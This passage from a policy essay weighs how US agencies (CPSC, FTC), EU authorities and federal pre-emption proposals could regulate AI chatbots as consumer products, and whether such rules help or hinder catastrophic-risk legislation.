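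Congress could still make the agencies harder to capture. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. On a commission with members of both parties, a supermajority requirement would stop the president's party from acting alone. It would also let a minority block a necessary recall, so Congress might apply it only to decisions to weaken or withdraw a rule.

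People disagree about how well the agency is doing its present job. It reports a record 542 recalls and warnings in a year, 32% more than the year before (CPSC). In October its inspector general credited its leaders with progress on management but still listed resources and computer security among its challenges (CPSC). Former commissioners, however, said in CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died* that the cuts are harming consumers. Both views could be right, because an agency can issue warnings quickly while doing less of the slow research behind new rules.

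In August 2025 the agency withdrew several such rules. It had estimated that one of them, on table saws, would prevent or reduce the severity of 49,176 injuries a year, with benefits of at least $1.28 billion. The agency also rescinded guidance that put a higher monetary value on saving a child's life than an adult's, saying that the guidance inflated the benefits of regulation. Without it, a rule to protect children from chatbots would be less likely to pass a cost-benefit test.

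Overseeing chatbots would not take a large share of the agency's budget. A team of 50 specialists at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or about 7% of the current budget. But the agency is losing staff, so it would have to take most of the team from its work on cribs and batteries. Congress would also first have to settle whether a chatbot on a website is a consumer product.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Europe's authorities

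The Federal Trade Commission is larger and doesn't have that problem, because its power over unfair and deceptive practices covers services as well as goods. The FTC has requested $426.71 million and 1,183 staff for fiscal year 2027, although many of those staff work on mergers and competition. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The commission has long held that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury, so the test suits diffuse harm better than most American law does. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' effects on children.

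The Federal Trade Commission usually acts after the fact and has no laboratories for testing products before sale. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its quickest way to win refunds for consumers. After *Slaughter*, it also answers to the president. It could act against false safety claims and manipulative features now, but it would need new powers and more engineers to run a testing system.

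Each EU member state has market-surveillance authorities that inspect goods and order dangerous ones off the market. In 2024 they sent 4,137 alerts through Safety Gate, their shared warning system. About 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU that year, more than a million for every alert. Inspectors already cannot keep up with parcels, so they will have little time to check chatbots as well.

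The AI Office is better placed, because the AI Act also lets it supervise a system such as ChatGPT when the same company developed both the chatbot and the model. It had about 125 staff in 2025. It has been able to demand information from providers and fine them since 2 August 2026, and according to Jahangir the Commission sent its first requests about three weeks later, reportedly to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, maintains that the Act is sufficient to deal with autonomous agents, while Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised its enforcement as too weak, and after only a few months it is too early to tell who is right.

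### Federal pre-emption of state laws

While the federal agencies struggle, American states have done most of the regulating. Their legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Companies complain that they cannot follow fifty sets of rules, and since late 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have tried to override, or pre-empt, state laws with federal law or policy.

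In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law to replace many of them, but proposed exempting state laws on child safety. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed every federal move since then, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The group is right that an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. An agency can if Congress has authorized it to, but Congress has passed no general AI law granting that authority.

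In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The pre-emption would probably cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act but not a ban on selling chatbot toys. New York's ban on AI products flattering children is harder to place, because it regulates a product's behaviour but might require a company to retrain its model.

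In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards with duties that increase with the size of the developer, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. A federal standard makes good sense for catastrophic risk, since a pathogen could spread across state lines and a developer cannot realistically train a separate model for each state. The case is weaker for consumer rules, because companies can adjust age checks and features by location, and researchers can compare states to learn what works.

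Neither proposal has become law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Political capital and shared institutions

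Leicht's last objection is that product regulation wastes political capital. He argues that legislators will pass only a limited number of AI laws, and that each one about scams or companion chatbots takes attention from rules on who builds the most powerful models and how. If the consumer rules prove unworkable, the backlash could discredit other AI rules too.

The states' record does not support the idea that legislators have a fixed amount of attention for AI. California's governor signed SB 53 and the first companion chatbot law within about two weeks of each other in 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and the children's chatbot law ten months later. Parents who testify about a child's death draw public attention that computer scientists' warnings about pathogens rarely get, and some of that attention may carry over to catastrophic-risk rules. But two states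 led by Democrats are a small sample, and Congress has far less time for AI than California's legislature does.

The risk of a backlash is more serious. Most of the 150 laws that companies call a patchwork have nothing to do with catastrophes, yet the June draft would have suspended the catastrophic-risk laws in particular. Pressure for pre-emption created by consumer rules could therefore lead to the suspension of SB 53. Legislators can reduce this risk by putting the two kinds of rules in separate statutes, so that a court or Congress can remove one without the other, and by keeping the consumer rules narrow enough to defend.

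The opposing argument is that consumer regulation builds institutions that will be useful in an emergency. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poison related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration could not then require safety tests, and its only legal ground for seizing the medicine was that the label wrongly called it an "elixir". But it already had inspectors and chemists across the country, who recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. The next year, Congress required proof of safety for new drugs. An agency set up to inspect chatbots would similarly have staff who could read logs, test safeguards and reach the right engineer outside working hours.

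Consumer evidence is a less reliable guide to catastrophic risk. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. But a drop in slips and falls did not show whether the pressure in a tower of petrol was safe. Similarly, if a chatbot gave wrong medicine doses less often, parents would benefit, but this would not show that the model was secure against theft or unable to help design a virus.

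Consumer and catastrophic-risk rules overlap most where the same safeguard protects against both kinds of harm, such as a filter that has to keep working throughout a long conversation. In those cases, a consumer agency's tests could save a security agency a lot of work. For theft, internal use and weapons, legislators would have to pay for separate expertise. The two programmes will compete somewhat for money and engineers, but the larger obstacle in the United States at present is that the main product-safety agency has lost about a sixth of its staff since 2024 and has not taken on chatbots.
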